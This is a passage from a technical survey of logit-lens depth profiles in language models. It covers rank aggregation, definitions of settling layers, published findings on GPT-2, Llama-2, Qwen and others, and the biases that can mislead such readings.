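Ranks run from 1 to tens of thousands, so the vertical axis should be logarithmic, with rank 1 at the top. On a linear axis, a change from 12 to 1 is too small to see next to a change from 8,000 to 400. Heatmaps, which show many positions at once, have the same problem with colour. In the first rank plots of *interpreting GPT*, the colour scale stopped at rank 100, so a token at rank 101 looked the same as one at rank 40,000.

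The horizontal axis can show the layer number or the fraction of the model's depth. Within one model, the layer number is better because it identifies the layer to patch or remove in a follow-up experiment. Fractions put models of different depths on the same scale. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal use both, giving layer 18 of 32 in a Llama model as 56.25%.

A layer's fractional depth depends on how the layers are counted. The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers, but the Transformers library returns 13 hidden states for it, as the forum post *Last layer hidden state* explains. Rathi lists the model as having 13 layers, presumably because the embedding is included. The sixth layer is at 50% of the depth without the embedding and at 54% (7 of 13) with it. Many programs also number layers from 0, as the 2020 plots do, so their "layer 6" is the seventh layer, at 58% (7 of 12) without the embedding.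 In a model this shallow, these conventions alone can move a result by eight percentage points.

### Combining many prompts

Suppose that at one layer the target has ranks 1, 2, 3, 40 and 9,000 on five prompts. The median rank is 3. The mean is 1,809, larger than four of the five values, because one prompt supplies nearly all of it. The geometric mean, which averages the logarithms of the ranks and converts back, is

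$$(1 \times 2 \times 3 \times 40 \times 9{,}000)^{1/5} \approx 18$$

The target is in the top 10 on 60% of the prompts. All four numbers are correct, and each would put the layer at a different height on a plot. Two more layers show how the curves diverge:

| Layer | Ranks on the five prompts | Median | Mean | Geometric mean | In top 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1, 2, 3, 40, 9,000 | 3 | 1,809 | 18 | 60% |
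| 11 | 1, 2, 3, 40, 900 | 3 | 189 | 12 | 60% |
| 12 | 1, 1, 1, 9, 900 | 1 | 182 | 6 | 80% |

The mean drops by 90% at layer 11, where only the worst prompt has changed, and barely moves at layer 12, where three of the other four prompts improve. The median and the top-10 share change little at layer 11 and a lot at layer 12. The important step would therefore appear at layer 11 in a plot of the mean but at layer 12 in a plot of the median.

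The geometric mean reflects both steps and suits a logarithmic axis, because a tenfold improvement on any one prompt changes it by the same factor. It is a good default for full-vocabulary ranks. The median describes a typical prompt and ignores extreme ones. A top-10 share is easy to explain but hides rank changes that don't cross the threshold. The arithmetic mean is hard to justify for full-vocabulary ranks, though it works well enough for ranks among four options, where no value can exceed 4.

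A single curve can't show how the prompts differ. Suppose that on five prompts the target stays at rank 1,000 and then jumps to rank 1, at layers 8, 9, 10, 11 and 12 respectively. The geometric mean rank at those layers is 251, 63, 16, 4 and 1, which looks like gradual improvement even though the rank changed suddenly on every prompt. The median does show a sudden jump, but it puts the jump at layer 10, which is wrong for four of the five prompts. Supporting a claim that predictions form gradually or suddenly therefore requires showing the individual curves, or at least a band containing the middle half of them.

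Standard deviations make poor bands for ranks because the bands can include impossible values. In the five-prompt example at layer 10, the mean minus one standard deviation is far below zero. Even with four options, Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal report an average of 1.04 ± 0.20 for one model, a range that extends below the best possible rank. Their standard deviations are still useful for showing how much the rank varies between questions. For Llama on MMLU-Pro, a set of hard exam questions, the option that the model finally chose had an average rank of 1.97 ± 1.05 just after the layer where the two researchers place the decision. With 100 questions, the average is uncertain by only about 0.1, but single questions typically differ from it by about a whole rank, so it is a poor guide to any one question.

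The average layer at which tokens settle also depends on which tokens are included. For Qwen3-0.6B, which has 28 layers, Rathi excludes tokens that settle before layer 10 because the early readings are unreliable, but includes tokens that never settle and counts them as settling at layer 28. Both choices make the average later.

### When a prediction settles

People often want one number from a profile, the layer at which the answer appears. There are several ways to define it. The prediction depth is the number of layers after which the top-ranked token no longer changes. If $t_k$ is the top-ranked token after layer $k$, then

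$$d = \min\{\ell : t_k = t_L \text{ for every } k \ge \ell\}$$

A simpler measure is the first layer at which the target is top-ranked, which is what the function in mlxterp's tutorial returns. The two differ whenever a token reaches the top and loses it again:

| After layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked token | the | Rome | Paris | Rome | Paris | Paris |
| Rank of *Paris* | 900 | 14 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

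*Paris* is first top-ranked after layer 3, but the prediction depth is 5. A fluke at a single layer can make the first measure too early, and a brief switch between near-equal candidates can make the second too late. The two measures also describe different tokens when the model is wrong. If the output had been *Rome*, the first top-ranked layer would still be that of *Paris*, but the prediction depth would be that of *Rome*.

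Other rules give different settling layers. Rathi takes the first layer at which the rank stays exactly the same for five layers in a row, or the last layer if this never happens. This gives layer 6 here. Under this rule, a token that reaches rank 1 at layer 25 of 28 and stays there counts as settling at layer 28, because it holds that rank for only four layers. The rule also counts a token as settled if it stays at rank 4,000 for five layers.

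Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal look for the layer with the largest drop in the average rank of the option the model finally chooses. Their printed formula subtracts in the wrong order and would find the largest rise, so anyone repeating the work should follow the description in words. For this one profile, the rule gives layer 2, where the rank of *Paris* drops from 900 to 14.

The answer "appears" at 33%, 50%, 83% or 100% of the depth, depending on the rule, so a published percentage is hard to use without its definition. Measuring the depth also requires every layer, since a plot that skips every other one can miss a change like the one at layer 4. For a set of prompts, finding the depth for each prompt and then summarising those depths is better than reading a depth off the averaged curve.

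### Checking the last layer

At the last layer, the lens performs the same operations as the model, so its logits should equal the model's own up to rounding. If they don't, the code has a bug, and the rest of the profile may also be wrong.

A user on Hugging Face's forum met this problem in *Outputs.hidden_states[0][-1] always returns the same logit regardless of the question*. The user decoded the final-layer states of a Llama 3.2 model as it generated a reply, and recovered every token shown except the first, which came out as the Chinese character 下 whatever the question was. The likely cause is that the code read the wrong position. On the first step, the library returns a state for every token in the prompt, and the code used the first token's state, which can't depend on any later token. On later steps, the library returns a state for only one position, so the same code works.

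The same code also normalised the last state again, although the library had probably already done so, and the later tokens still came out right. Comparing top tokens is therefore too weak a test. A better test is to compare all the logits with those the model returns, on several prompts. Some models also rescale or cap their logits after the unembedding, and the lens has to repeat that step for its probabilities to match.

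Earlier layers can be misnumbered even when the last layer is correct. You can check their numbering by counting the states and confirming that the one labelled 0 is the embedding of the input token.

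## What published depth profiles show

In most published depth profiles, the model's eventual answer is hard to read through the logit lens in the first half of the layers. The profiles differ in whether the answer then emerges gradually or suddenly, and researchers disagree about whether a late rise means the model computed the answer late.

### GPT-2 XL in 2020

The oldest profiles, in *interpreting GPT*, come from running the 48-layer GPT-2 on a few short passages, the main one taken from the abstract of the GPT-3 paper.

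The early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". Some guesses were nonsense, such as "Garland". By the middle layers, the model's final choice was usually among the top candidates, though not always first. nostalgebraist took this to mean that the model had "got the gist" by then. But the final choice could be wrong. After "model with 175", an early guess was "million" and the final choice was a comma, but the text continued with "billion".

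Repetition appeared surprisingly late. In the "plasma" example, the repeated word ranked low until the last few layers. In another text, the lens showed the pattern only in the upper half of the model, even after several repetitions. The plots measure when the repeated token becomes readable at the position that predicts it. nostalgebraist inferred that the model loses the visible pattern and later recovers it in some other way.

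Many input tokens dropped quickly in rank at first, then stayed in the hundreds or thousands. Three commas in the same passage had very different curves, so what the layers preserve depends on context as well as on the token. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M (a small model from Meta), the lens often ranked the input token first in more than half the layers. The post's broader claim that later states almost never look like the input therefore doesn't hold for every model.

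These results are now mainly of historical interest because they come from a few passages in one model and have no averages. *Darkness Visible* (2026) gives averages for a 12-layer model over 204,800 tokens. The lens's top guess was correct for 3.0% of tokens after the first layer, 8.6% after the sixth, 22.7% after the ninth and 39.0% at the output. Accuracy improves gradually, as described in 2020, but more than three-quarters of the final accuracy comes after the sixth layer. This measure is stricter than the 2020 one because it counts only cases where the lens ranks the correct token first.

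### English words in the middle of Llama-2

Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), in *Do Llamas Work in English?*, used the logit lens to test whether a model trained mostly on English uses English as an intermediate step when it works in another language. They studied the 7, 13 and 70 billion parameter versions of Llama-2, which have 32, 40 and 80 layers respectively.

A typical prompt listed four French words with their Chinese translations, then gave "fleur" and left the Chinese blank. The correct continuation is 花, and the English word "flower" does not appear in the prompt. In two other tasks, the model had to repeat a Chinese word or fill a gap in a Chinese sentence. All 139 Chinese words were single tokens with single-token English equivalents, so the lens could directly give a probability for the Chinese and English versions of each word. The team ran the same tests in German,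 French and Russian.

In the translation and gap-filling tasks, neither version had noticeable probability in the first half of the layers. The English word then rose sharply around the middle and later declined, while the Chinese word grew slowly and shot up in the last five layers. This happened at all three sizes. For translation in the 70B model, the team divided the layers into three phases:

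| Layers | Entropy of the lens's distribution | Leading language |
|---|---|---|
| 1–40 | about 14 bits | none |
| 41–70 | 1–2 bits | English |
| 71–80 | low | Chinese |

Llama-2's vocabulary has 32,000 tokens, so a uniform distribution over them would have an entropy of about 15 bits. The study plots probability, so a rise in rank during the flat first half would barely be visible.

Wendler and colleagues rejected the explanation that Llama-2 translates into English and then into Chinese, partly because of a second measurement. They estimated how much of each hidden state lies in directions that affect the unembedding's scores, relative to the vector of a typical token. This was around 20% until layer 70 and rose to 30% as Chinese replaced English in the lens's readings. For most of the model's depth, then, most of the hidden state has little effect on the lens's scores.

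One proposed explanation is that the middle layers represent concepts rather than words, and that these concepts lie closest to the vectors for English tokens because about 90% of the training text was English. This is an inference that the profile alone can't confirm. "Flower" would rank first whether the model was translating internally into English or representing a concept that happens to lie near an English word.

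The English lead was weaker when the task was only to repeat a word. In Chinese, the English and Chinese versions of the word rose together. Wendler and colleagues think this may be because every Chinese word in the test had its own token, while only 13% of the Russian words did. They also report initial evidence that Mistral-7B behaves the same way.

### Four proposed stages

In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) proposed a more general account of what happens at each depth. They deleted single layers or swapped neighbouring ones in GPT-2, Pythia and Phi models of up to 6.9 billion parameters, then tested the altered models on one million tokens from the Pile, a large public text dataset. The models kept 72–95% of their prediction accuracy, except when the change involved the first layer or, in Pythia, the last.

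Lad and colleagues combined these results with lens measurements and earlier research to suggest four stages:

| Stage | Proposed function | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | Combine pieces of words and names | Deleting the first layer ruins the output, and early attention is mostly to nearby tokens |
| Feature engineering | Build up information about the context | Other studies can extract more and more information from the states, but the lens shows little progress |
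| Prediction ensembling | Turn this information into candidate tokens | From about halfway, the lens's distribution moves quickly towards the final one, and neurons that promote particular tokens become common |
| Residual sharpening | Remove features that add noise to the prediction | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them |

The lens provides the most evidence about the third stage. For the second, its mostly negative result fits both explanations of a late answer. The model may not have started on its prediction, or it may have made progress in a form that the unembedding does not score. Lad and colleagues describe the change at the midpoint as hidden states aligning more closely with the vocabulary, which is partly a claim about how readable the states are.

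"Sharpening" doesn't always describe the last stage accurately either. In some Pythia models, the lens's distribution became less sharp in the final layers, with its entropy rising. Lad and colleagues present the four stages as a hypothesis and caution that the boundaries are fuzzy, stages can overlap, and averages over many tokens may hide what happens to particular kinds of token.

In 2020, nostalgebraist suggested that GPT-2 works with predictions almost from the start. In the later four-stage account, however, most of the first half of a model's layers build information that isn't yet a prediction.

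Later work has kept that general order but changed the number of stages. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* proposes three, based on fitted lenses. *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (Gupta, Yeung and colleagues, 2025) proposes two. Early layers guess frequent tokens, and later layers use the context to refine those guesses.

### Whether harder problems use more layers

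If a profile tracks a computation, the answers to harder problems should become readable at later layers. Curth and colleagues tested this with their family puzzles, in which more steps make a puzzle harder. A two-step story says that Michael has a son called John and that John has a sister named Elizabeth, then asks what Elizabeth is to Michael. The longest stories had ten steps, and there were 100 stories at each length. Every answer was a single token, such as "daughter" or "nephew".

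Researchers measured how often the lens ranked the correct answer first at each layer, and the total probability it gave to the 14 possible answers. In most of the smaller models, both curves began to rise at the same layer regardless of story length. In Phi-4-Reasoning, Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, the curves began to rise several layers earlier for easy stories than for hard ones.

Curth and colleagues call this limited evidence that models adapt their use of depth, which seems right. The smaller models were poor at the task, so we can learn little from their profiles about how a model uses its layers when it can solve a problem. The measure of total probability also rises when a model narrows the answer to family words, even if it hasn't identified the correct one.

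Curth and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Hu and colleagues that found no systematic difference in relative depth use between easy and hard tasks. They suggest that the study missed a difference because it defined difficulty more loosely than they did and averaged over all the tokens of long answers.

The clearest effects came from further training. Curth and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Pythia models on 1,000 of these stories, either by updating all the weights or by using LoRA, which adds a small trainable correction to chosen weight matrices, here only those in the attention layers. The LoRA models solved easy and hard stories at similar depths. In the models with all weights updated, family words became readable at much earlier layers, especially in larger models, and accuracy rose at later layers for hard stories than for easy ones. These models also lost their general language ability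 and did worse on stories longer than those in training. So training on a single task can produce adaptive depth, but that is weak evidence that ordinary models have it.

### The hard decision layer

Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal argue that, on multiple-choice questions, each model commits to an answer at one fixed layer, the "hard decision layer". They tested four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of four sets, ranking only the answer letters.

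On QASC, a set of science questions that require combining facts, the results were:

| Model | Decision layer | Average rank of the final choice, one layer before → at that layer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Accuracy at output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25 of 36 | 2.31 → 1.04 | 31% | 70% | 72% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 2.35 → 1.42 | 28% | 59% | 74% |
| Granite-3.3-2B | 32 of 40 | 2.41 → 1.56 | 27% | 51% | 67% |
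| Mistral-7B | 20 of 32 | 1.86 → 1.32 | 38% | 56% | 62% |

This layer is defined as the one with the largest drop in average rank, so every profile that improves has one, and finding it in every model isn't evidence in itself. The size of the drop and whether it happens at the same place each time are what matter.

On all four question sets, Qwen's final choice ranks first at a near-chance rate just before layer 25 and almost always just after it. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy rises from 26% to 87% across that layer and is 86% at the output. The change is less complete in the other models. Llama's accuracy on QASC, for example, is 15 points higher at the output than just after its decision layer.

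The accuracy columns are also hard to interpret. One caption describes them as averages over the layers before the decision layer and over the rest, while another describes the same numbers as values at single layers. If they are averages, a gradual rise in accuracy would also produce a large gap between the columns. The ranks are better evidence of a sudden change because they come from two neighbouring layers.

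The layer was the same in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and question set. Both exceptions were on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, where the layer changed from 18 to 23 in Llama and from 32 to 33 in Granite. None of the four models scored much above 40% on that set, so there may have been no clear decision to locate. The layer also stayed the same when Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal gave Qwen and Llama three or five options instead of four.

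The layer also stayed in place after further training, except in Llama on SuperGPQA, where it moved back to layer 18. The researchers take this as a sign that the layer depends on the architecture rather than on training. But they trained with LoRA, and Curth and colleagues found that LoRA hardly changed the depth at which answers became readable, while updating all the weights changed it a lot. The layer may have stayed in place only because LoRA changes the model less than full training does.

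The answer's label became readable at the decision layer, but the model may have settled on the answer's content earlier. Results with different labels support this distinction. With Roman numerals instead of letters, Qwen's accuracy at the output was slightly higher, at 77%, but its accuracy after layer 25 was only 57%. Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal acknowledge that earlier layers might represent an option as "b" or "second", which their measure would miss.

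They also suggest one could remove up to 43.75% of Llama's layers for multiple-choice tasks, because those layers come after the decision. Based on their own QASC figures, this would lower accuracy by at least 15 points unless further training made up for the loss.

Gupta and colleagues used a tuned lens on Pythia 6.9B and found a less abrupt process. In the first half of the model, all the valid answers rose to the top of the ranking. In the second half, on MMLU exam questions, the top choice kept switching between letters, with some preference for A in the middle layers. Narrowing the ranking to four letters and settling on one of them are separate events, and the hard decision layer concerns only the second.

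### Rank trajectories as a sign of uncertainty

A model can give a wrong answer with high probability, so it would be useful if the path to the answer showed how reliable it was. Rathi tested this on 2,500 sentences with Qwen3-0.6B, sorting the profiles of the correct next token into three types:

| Type | Description | Tokens | Correct token ranked first at any layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth Early | Enters the top 100 before halfway | 6,308 | 47.4% |
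| Flat or Erratic | Stays low or moves up and down | 23,998 | 41.5% |
| Late Rise | Improves sharply only in the last quarter | 6,017 | 27.8% |

At the output, the model was wrong on 86.1% of the Late Rise tokens, even when Rathi accepted synonyms and similar words. A 0.6B model is wrong about most words in ordinary text, so this error rate alone doesn't make Late Rise a strong warning sign. For 81.4% of verbs, the correct token never ranked first at any layer. Of the Flat or Erratic tokens, the largest type, 41.5% ranked first at some layer, although Rathi describes them as tokens the model was never close to predicting.

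Rathi then combined three features of each profile into an uncertainty score: how steadily the rank improved, how early the token entered the top 100, and how many layers it spent in the top 10. Rathi compared this score with the model's output probability using AUROC, the chance that a measure correctly orders a randomly chosen right prediction and a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The score reached 0.815 and the output probability 0.778. Among predictions with probabilities between 0.4 and 0.6, where extra information would be most useful, the score did much worse, at 0.601 against 0.837.

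A more basic problem with the comparison is that computing the score requires the correct token. In real use, nobody knows that token in advance. Anyone who did could check whether the model ranked it first, and under exact matching that check would have an AUROC of 1. The result therefore doesn't show that a profile can warn users about an unknown error. A practical score would have to track the token the model chose or use no target token. *TriLens* (2026) takes the second approach, using the lens's entropy at every layer to detect false statements.

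In *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) used a tuned lens to track the probability of the model's chosen answer across layers, for five models and 11 multiple-choice datasets. The probability jumped at about the same layers whether the answer was right or wrong. Wrong answers ended with somewhat lower probability, but the curves had similar shapes.

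Kim and colleagues also correlated errors with prediction depth. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive, so wrong answers tend to settle later. But the effect is small. Fifty-eight of the correlations are below 0.3, and a correlation of 0.3 accounts for only 9% of the variation. The largest is 0.484. (Their text gives different figures, with 97% positive and 80% below 0.3.)

These findings don't contradict Rathi's, because the profiles follow different tokens. When Qwen3-0.6B is wrong, Rathi's profile follows the correct token, which doesn't reach first place, while Kim and colleagues follow the wrong token that does. The correct token can rise late and only partway while the wrong one rises early and with high confidence.

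Rathi's other main result is that the settling layer varies with the type of word. Conjunctions settled at layer 21.9 on average and proper nouns at 27.9. Because of how Rathi counts tokens that never settle, the average for proper nouns mostly reflects that they hardly ever met the rule. Gupta and colleagues used a different lens and rule on four larger models and found a similar order, with words such as "the" and "of" becoming readable before nouns and verbs. This agreement makes the pattern more credible than either study would alone. They also found that the first token of a several-token fact, such as "New" in "New York City", appeared at a later layer than the rest.

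### Recurring shapes and the late drop

Most of these profiles have one of three shapes. The token's rank number can fall steadily over many layers, as in most of the GPT-2 plots. It can change little at first and then drop sharply within a few layers as the token reaches the top, as with the answer letters in Qwen3-4B. Or one token can rank first in the middle layers and then be replaced by another, as "flower" is by 花.

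Averages can blur the first two shapes. Average accuracy in *Darkness Visible* rises smoothly, but individual examples differ widely. "Lincoln" ranks first after "Abraham" from the first layer, while "second" in a sentence about the speed of light ranks first only at the last layer. The shape can also depend on the model. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) measured how often the lens's top three tokens included the model's final choice, using two models that take audio as input. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the rate reached 40% in the middle layers and rose steadily from layer 21. In Kimi-Audio, it was zero before layer 19 and jumped at layer 21.

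A model can drop a token that ranked first in earlier layers without making a mistake. In *Darkness Visible*, "planet" ranks first until the second-to-last layer, where "moon" overtakes it. Llama-2 has to drop "flower" to answer in Chinese. But in Phi-4-Reasoning, the correct family word often lost first place to a row of underscores.

The sharp late drop is the hardest to interpret. The model may compute the answer in those layers, or it may have represented the answer earlier in directions that the unembedding doesn't score. Attention may also have copied the information late from another position, which would fit the "plasma" example.

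Patching can help separate these explanations. Gupta and colleagues took the hidden state from a question about whether a text was positive or negative and copied it into a run on an MMLU question, at the same layer. When they patched early layers of Pythia 6.9B, the model still answered with a letter, but when they patched later layers, it answered "positive" or "negative". The change came at about the depth where their lens first showed all the valid options at the top. So the kind of answer required became readable at about the same depth as it began to determine the output. The experiment didn't test when the model chooses between A, B, C and D.

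Curth and colleagues changed one relationship in a family story, then restored the original hidden state at a single layer and position to see whether the original answer came back. In longer stories, restoring the state at the final position began to bring back the original answer at earlier layers, but in the larger models the answers to these stories became readable at later layers. The information seems to reach the final position earlier but take more layers to become a readable answer. The earlier arrival didn't appear in a second set of stories with more varied relationships.

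A successful patch still doesn't show that the answer already existed at that layer. Curth and colleagues note that restoring the changed word's embedding, before any layer has run, would fully bring back the original prediction. At that point the model has all the information needed to compute the answer but hasn't computed anything yet.

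## How a profile misleads within one model

A profile can mislead even when the code is correct. The lens may score some tokens high whatever the prompt, so their rank may have little to do with what the model has read. Ranking high at some layer is also neither necessary nor sufficient for a token to affect the output.

### Tokens that score high whatever the prompt

Belrose and colleagues call the logit lens biased because it systematically gives certain tokens more probability than the final layer does. To measure the bias at layer $\ell$, they average the model's final distribution over every position in a large sample of text, which gives $\bar p$. They average the lens's distribution over the same positions, which gives $\bar q_\ell$. The bias is the KL divergence between the two averages:

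$$\text{bias}_\ell = D(\bar p \,\|\, \bar q_\ell) = \sum_v \bar p(v)\log_2\frac{\bar p(v)}{\bar q_\ell(v)}$$

Because the averaging comes first, errors that differ from prompt to prompt can cancel. Here is an invented case with two tokens, *Paris* and *Rome*, and two equally common prompts:

| | *Paris*, prompt about France | *Paris*, prompt about Italy | Average | Bias (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
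| Layer A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layer B | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Layer C | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.155 | 0.47 |
| Final output | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 | |

The reading at layer A doesn't depend on the prompt, and the one at layer B ranks the wrong city first on both prompts, yet neither is biased, so low bias doesn't show that the readings are good. Layer C is biased against *Paris* and never ranks it first, but still gives it thirty times more probability on the French prompt than on the Italian one. High bias does show that the readings match the output poorly, because the average divergence on single prompts is always at least as large as the bias.

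Belrose and colleagues found that the lens had a bias of around 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B. This means the lens gives tokens drawn from the model's average output 16 to 32 times less probability, by geometric mean, than the model does. For comparison, they measured a bias of 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, and even 4 bits is nearly 600 times that. The final outputs of two models of very different sizes can therefore match closely in how often they predict each token, while the lens's readings from the middle of a single model are far off.

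But the plain lens fails on some models, including GPT-Neo. In 2021, nostalgebraist tried to fix this by running the model's last layer on the intermediate state before decoding it. Belrose and colleagues used that version here, so the 4 to 5 bits of bias remained despite the attempted fix. The bias may well be smaller in models where the lens works better.

Constant offsets and outlier dimensions can cause this kind of bias, which again shows up as the same few tokens ranking high on unrelated prompts.

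### Reading a biased profile as changing beliefs

Belrose and colleagues argue that a biased series of predictions can't be read as a series of beliefs that respond to evidence. Somebody who knows that tomorrow they will think rain more likely should think it more likely today. For a rational agent, the current probability of any token $v$ equals the average of its possible later values:

$$p_\ell(v) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,p_{\ell+1}(v) \mid \text{what the agent knows at } \ell\,\big]$$

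An agent that breaks this rule will lose money to anyone who knows which way its beliefs will move. Suppose the lens gives commas an average probability of 1% at some layer, while 5% of the tokens in the text are commas. At every position, a bettor buys a ticket that pays a dollar if the next token is a comma, at a price of one dollar times the lens's probability for a comma. The tickets cost 1 cent and pay 5 cents on average, so the bettor gains an average of 4 cents per position without reading the text. Philosophers call a set of bets that exploits incoherent beliefs a Dutch book.

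The argument is a good reason not to treat the lens's probabilities as a rational agent's degrees of belief, but it doesn't show that the readings are uninformative. Nobody trained the middle layers to give calibrated probabilities through the unembedding, and the model gets no new evidence between layers, because the whole prompt is there from the start. Comparing two prompts at the same layer is also still useful when the readings are quite biased. At layer C in the table, for example, anyone who knows that the lens underrates *Paris* can still tell the French prompt from the Italian one.

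A rising profile isn't a sign of bias either. Between layer A and the final output, the probability of whichever city the model chooses rises from 0.50 to 0.90 on both prompts. This rise comes from selecting the token after the outcome is known, so it isn't a predictable movement. The average probability of *Paris* stays at 0.50, as the rule requires. Testing for bias therefore means following a token fixed in advance across all the prompts, including those where the model doesn't choose it.

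An unbiased lens can also break the rule. Layer B has zero bias, but a bettor who reads the prompts would win easily against it. The bias measure covers only bets that can be placed without reading the prompts, so zero bias is weak evidence that a profile records beliefs.

### Common tokens

A few tokens make up much of any text. Gupta and colleagues counted tokens in the English Wikipedia with the tokenisers of four models and found that the ten most common made up about 23–25% of the text, and the next 90 another 16–20%. So if every prompt were given the same list of tokens, ordered by frequency, the actual next token would be in the top 10 about a quarter of the time and in the top 100 about 40% of the time. A lens whose ranking resembled this list would seem to predict the next token fairly well without using any information from the hidden state.

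In GPT-2, the final norm gives each token a fixed bonus that pushes the ranking toward frequent tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2023), in *Transformer Language Models Handle Word Frequency in Prediction Head*, found that in GPT-2 small this bonus has a rank correlation of 0.78 with how often the token occurs in the training text. The bonus improves the model's final output. When they removed it, perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose from 19.4 to 65.9. But the logit lens applies the same norm at every layer, so it also adds the bonus to states that may contain very little information about the next token.

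A self-described beginner measured the effect on the lens in a small study posted on a forum in 2026. The study used 60 prompts and followed the token that GPT-2 small ranked first in its final output. The correlation between the bonus and the logarithm of token frequency was 0.656. At layer 0, the earliest, removing the bonus moved the followed token's median rank from 44 to 911 (the post counts ranks from 0, so it gives 43 and 910).

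So the bonus accounted for much of the good rank at that layer. The evidence is limited to one small model and few prompts, although Kobayashi and colleagues' result makes it more believable. The test is also slightly biased against the lens, because the target was the token that the model chose with the bonus in place. A decoder without the bonus will rank common targets too low, even at a layer that represents the context well. And a rank of 911 is still in the top 2% of the vocabulary, which may partly reflect real information about the prompt and partly frequency information stored elsewhere.

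The second possibility matters more in larger models. Kobayashi and colleagues measured the divergence between each model's average prediction and the token frequencies in its training text, which was 0.14 for all four sizes of GPT-2. Removing the bonus raised it to 0.83 in the small model and 0.34 in the medium one, but only to 0.17 in the large and XL models. The larger models still predicted common tokens about as often as before, so subtracting this term from the lens would not remove the effect of frequency from a GPT-2 XL profile. Models with RMSNorm have no such term in the final norm, but a constant vector in the residual stream could have the same effect.

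Using a tuned lens, Gupta and colleagues report a strong preference for common tokens in early layers. In Pythia 6.9B, more than 75% of the top-ranked tokens at layer 1 were among the ten most common, compared with 33% of the model's final predictions. They conclude that the model starts from a statistical guess because attention has not yet gathered enough context. But the lens could also produce this preference. It is fitted to reproduce the model's final output, so when a state contains little useful information, the best it can do is give the average output, which also favours common tokens. Gupta and colleagues report ablations of the lens to support their interpretation, but the top-ranked tokens alone can't show whether the preference comes from the model or the lens.

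Frequency could also partly explain why both Rathi and Gupta et al. found that function words such as "the" became readable before nouns and verbs. If tokens were ranked by frequency, function words would already be near the top, so their ranks would need to improve less. Comparing nouns with function words of similar frequency would be a fairer test, though few nouns are common enough.

### Readable but unused, used but unreadable

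A token can rank first because an earlier step of the computation left it there, even if no later layer uses it. Barez and colleagues call this "leftover" information. Lincroft and colleagues warn that later layers can also overwrite it. Gupta and colleagues found that in Pythia 6.9B, about 80% of the very common tokens that ranked first at layer 1 were not the final prediction. For tokens outside the 1,000 most common, the figure was close to 100%.

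Ni and Zou (2026), in *Silent Dissent*, give an example of a readable token that didn't decide the answer. They used questions with an intermediate step that nobody states, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located. The model has to get from the building to Spain and from Spain to Madrid. Scripted participants in the conversation then all gave the same wrong answer, say Rome, and the model sometimes switched to it. At the point where it began its new answer, Ni and Zou checked whether "Spain" was among the top 100 tokens, and subtracted the result for a control country. These are the average differences for the cases where the model switched:

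| Model | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 0.24 | 0.05 |

In a fourth model, Llama-3.1-8B, the difference was negligible with either lens. In the other three, and most clearly in Qwen3.5-4B, the Jacobian lens could still show "Spain" when the model answered "Rome". Someone who saw only that reading might have predicted "Madrid".

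Reading the logit lens column as evidence that the model has dropped Spain would be the opposite mistake, because the near-zero values depend on the cut-off at 100. Without a cut-off, the logit lens also ranked "Spain" above the control country, and in Gemma it did so slightly more clearly than the Jacobian lens. The gap between the lenses also depends on the choice of layers. For Qwen3.6-27B, Ni and Zou chose layers where the Jacobian lens had already done better on other questions, so their result shows only that the advantage persisted when the model switched. They chose Gemma's layers without looking at the logit lens, so that comparison is cleaner.

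The lens can give the answer a low probability even when the answer appears in the model's own text. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, describe a maths problem on which Qwen2.5-14B wrote an inequality ending in the answer, 16. At that step the lens gave "16" a probability of 0.00. At the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum value was therefore 16, the probability was 1.00. Li and colleagues suggest that the reading may reflect the model's commitment to an answer token rather than whether the model has found the solution.

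Removing the information and checking whether the output changes is a more direct test of use. If the output changes, the model probably used the information, provided that the removal damaged nothing else. As Barez and colleagues point out, an unchanged output doesn't show that the information went unused, because the model may have a second copy of it or another route to the same answer.

### Agreement with other ways of decoding

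Li and colleagues also offer evidence in the lens's favour. They studied whether models settle on an answer before their written reasoning reaches it. At each reasoning step, they counted the model as committed if the lens gave the correct answer's token a probability above 0.3. They checked this measure against Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a separate prompt designed to make the model describe the state's content.

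The comparison covered three models, seven sets of questions and 8,864 reasoning steps:

| | Middle layers | Final layers |
|---|---|---|
| Both methods give the same result | 75.6% | 74.7% |
| Only the lens finds the answer | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| Only Patchscopes finds the answer | 24.4% | 23.8% |

Li and colleagues also compared the logit lens with a tuned lens on four combinations of model and question set, and the two gave the same yes-or-no result on at least 99.2% of steps. They conclude that the logit lens is conservative, meaning it may miss an answer but rarely finds one that isn't there.

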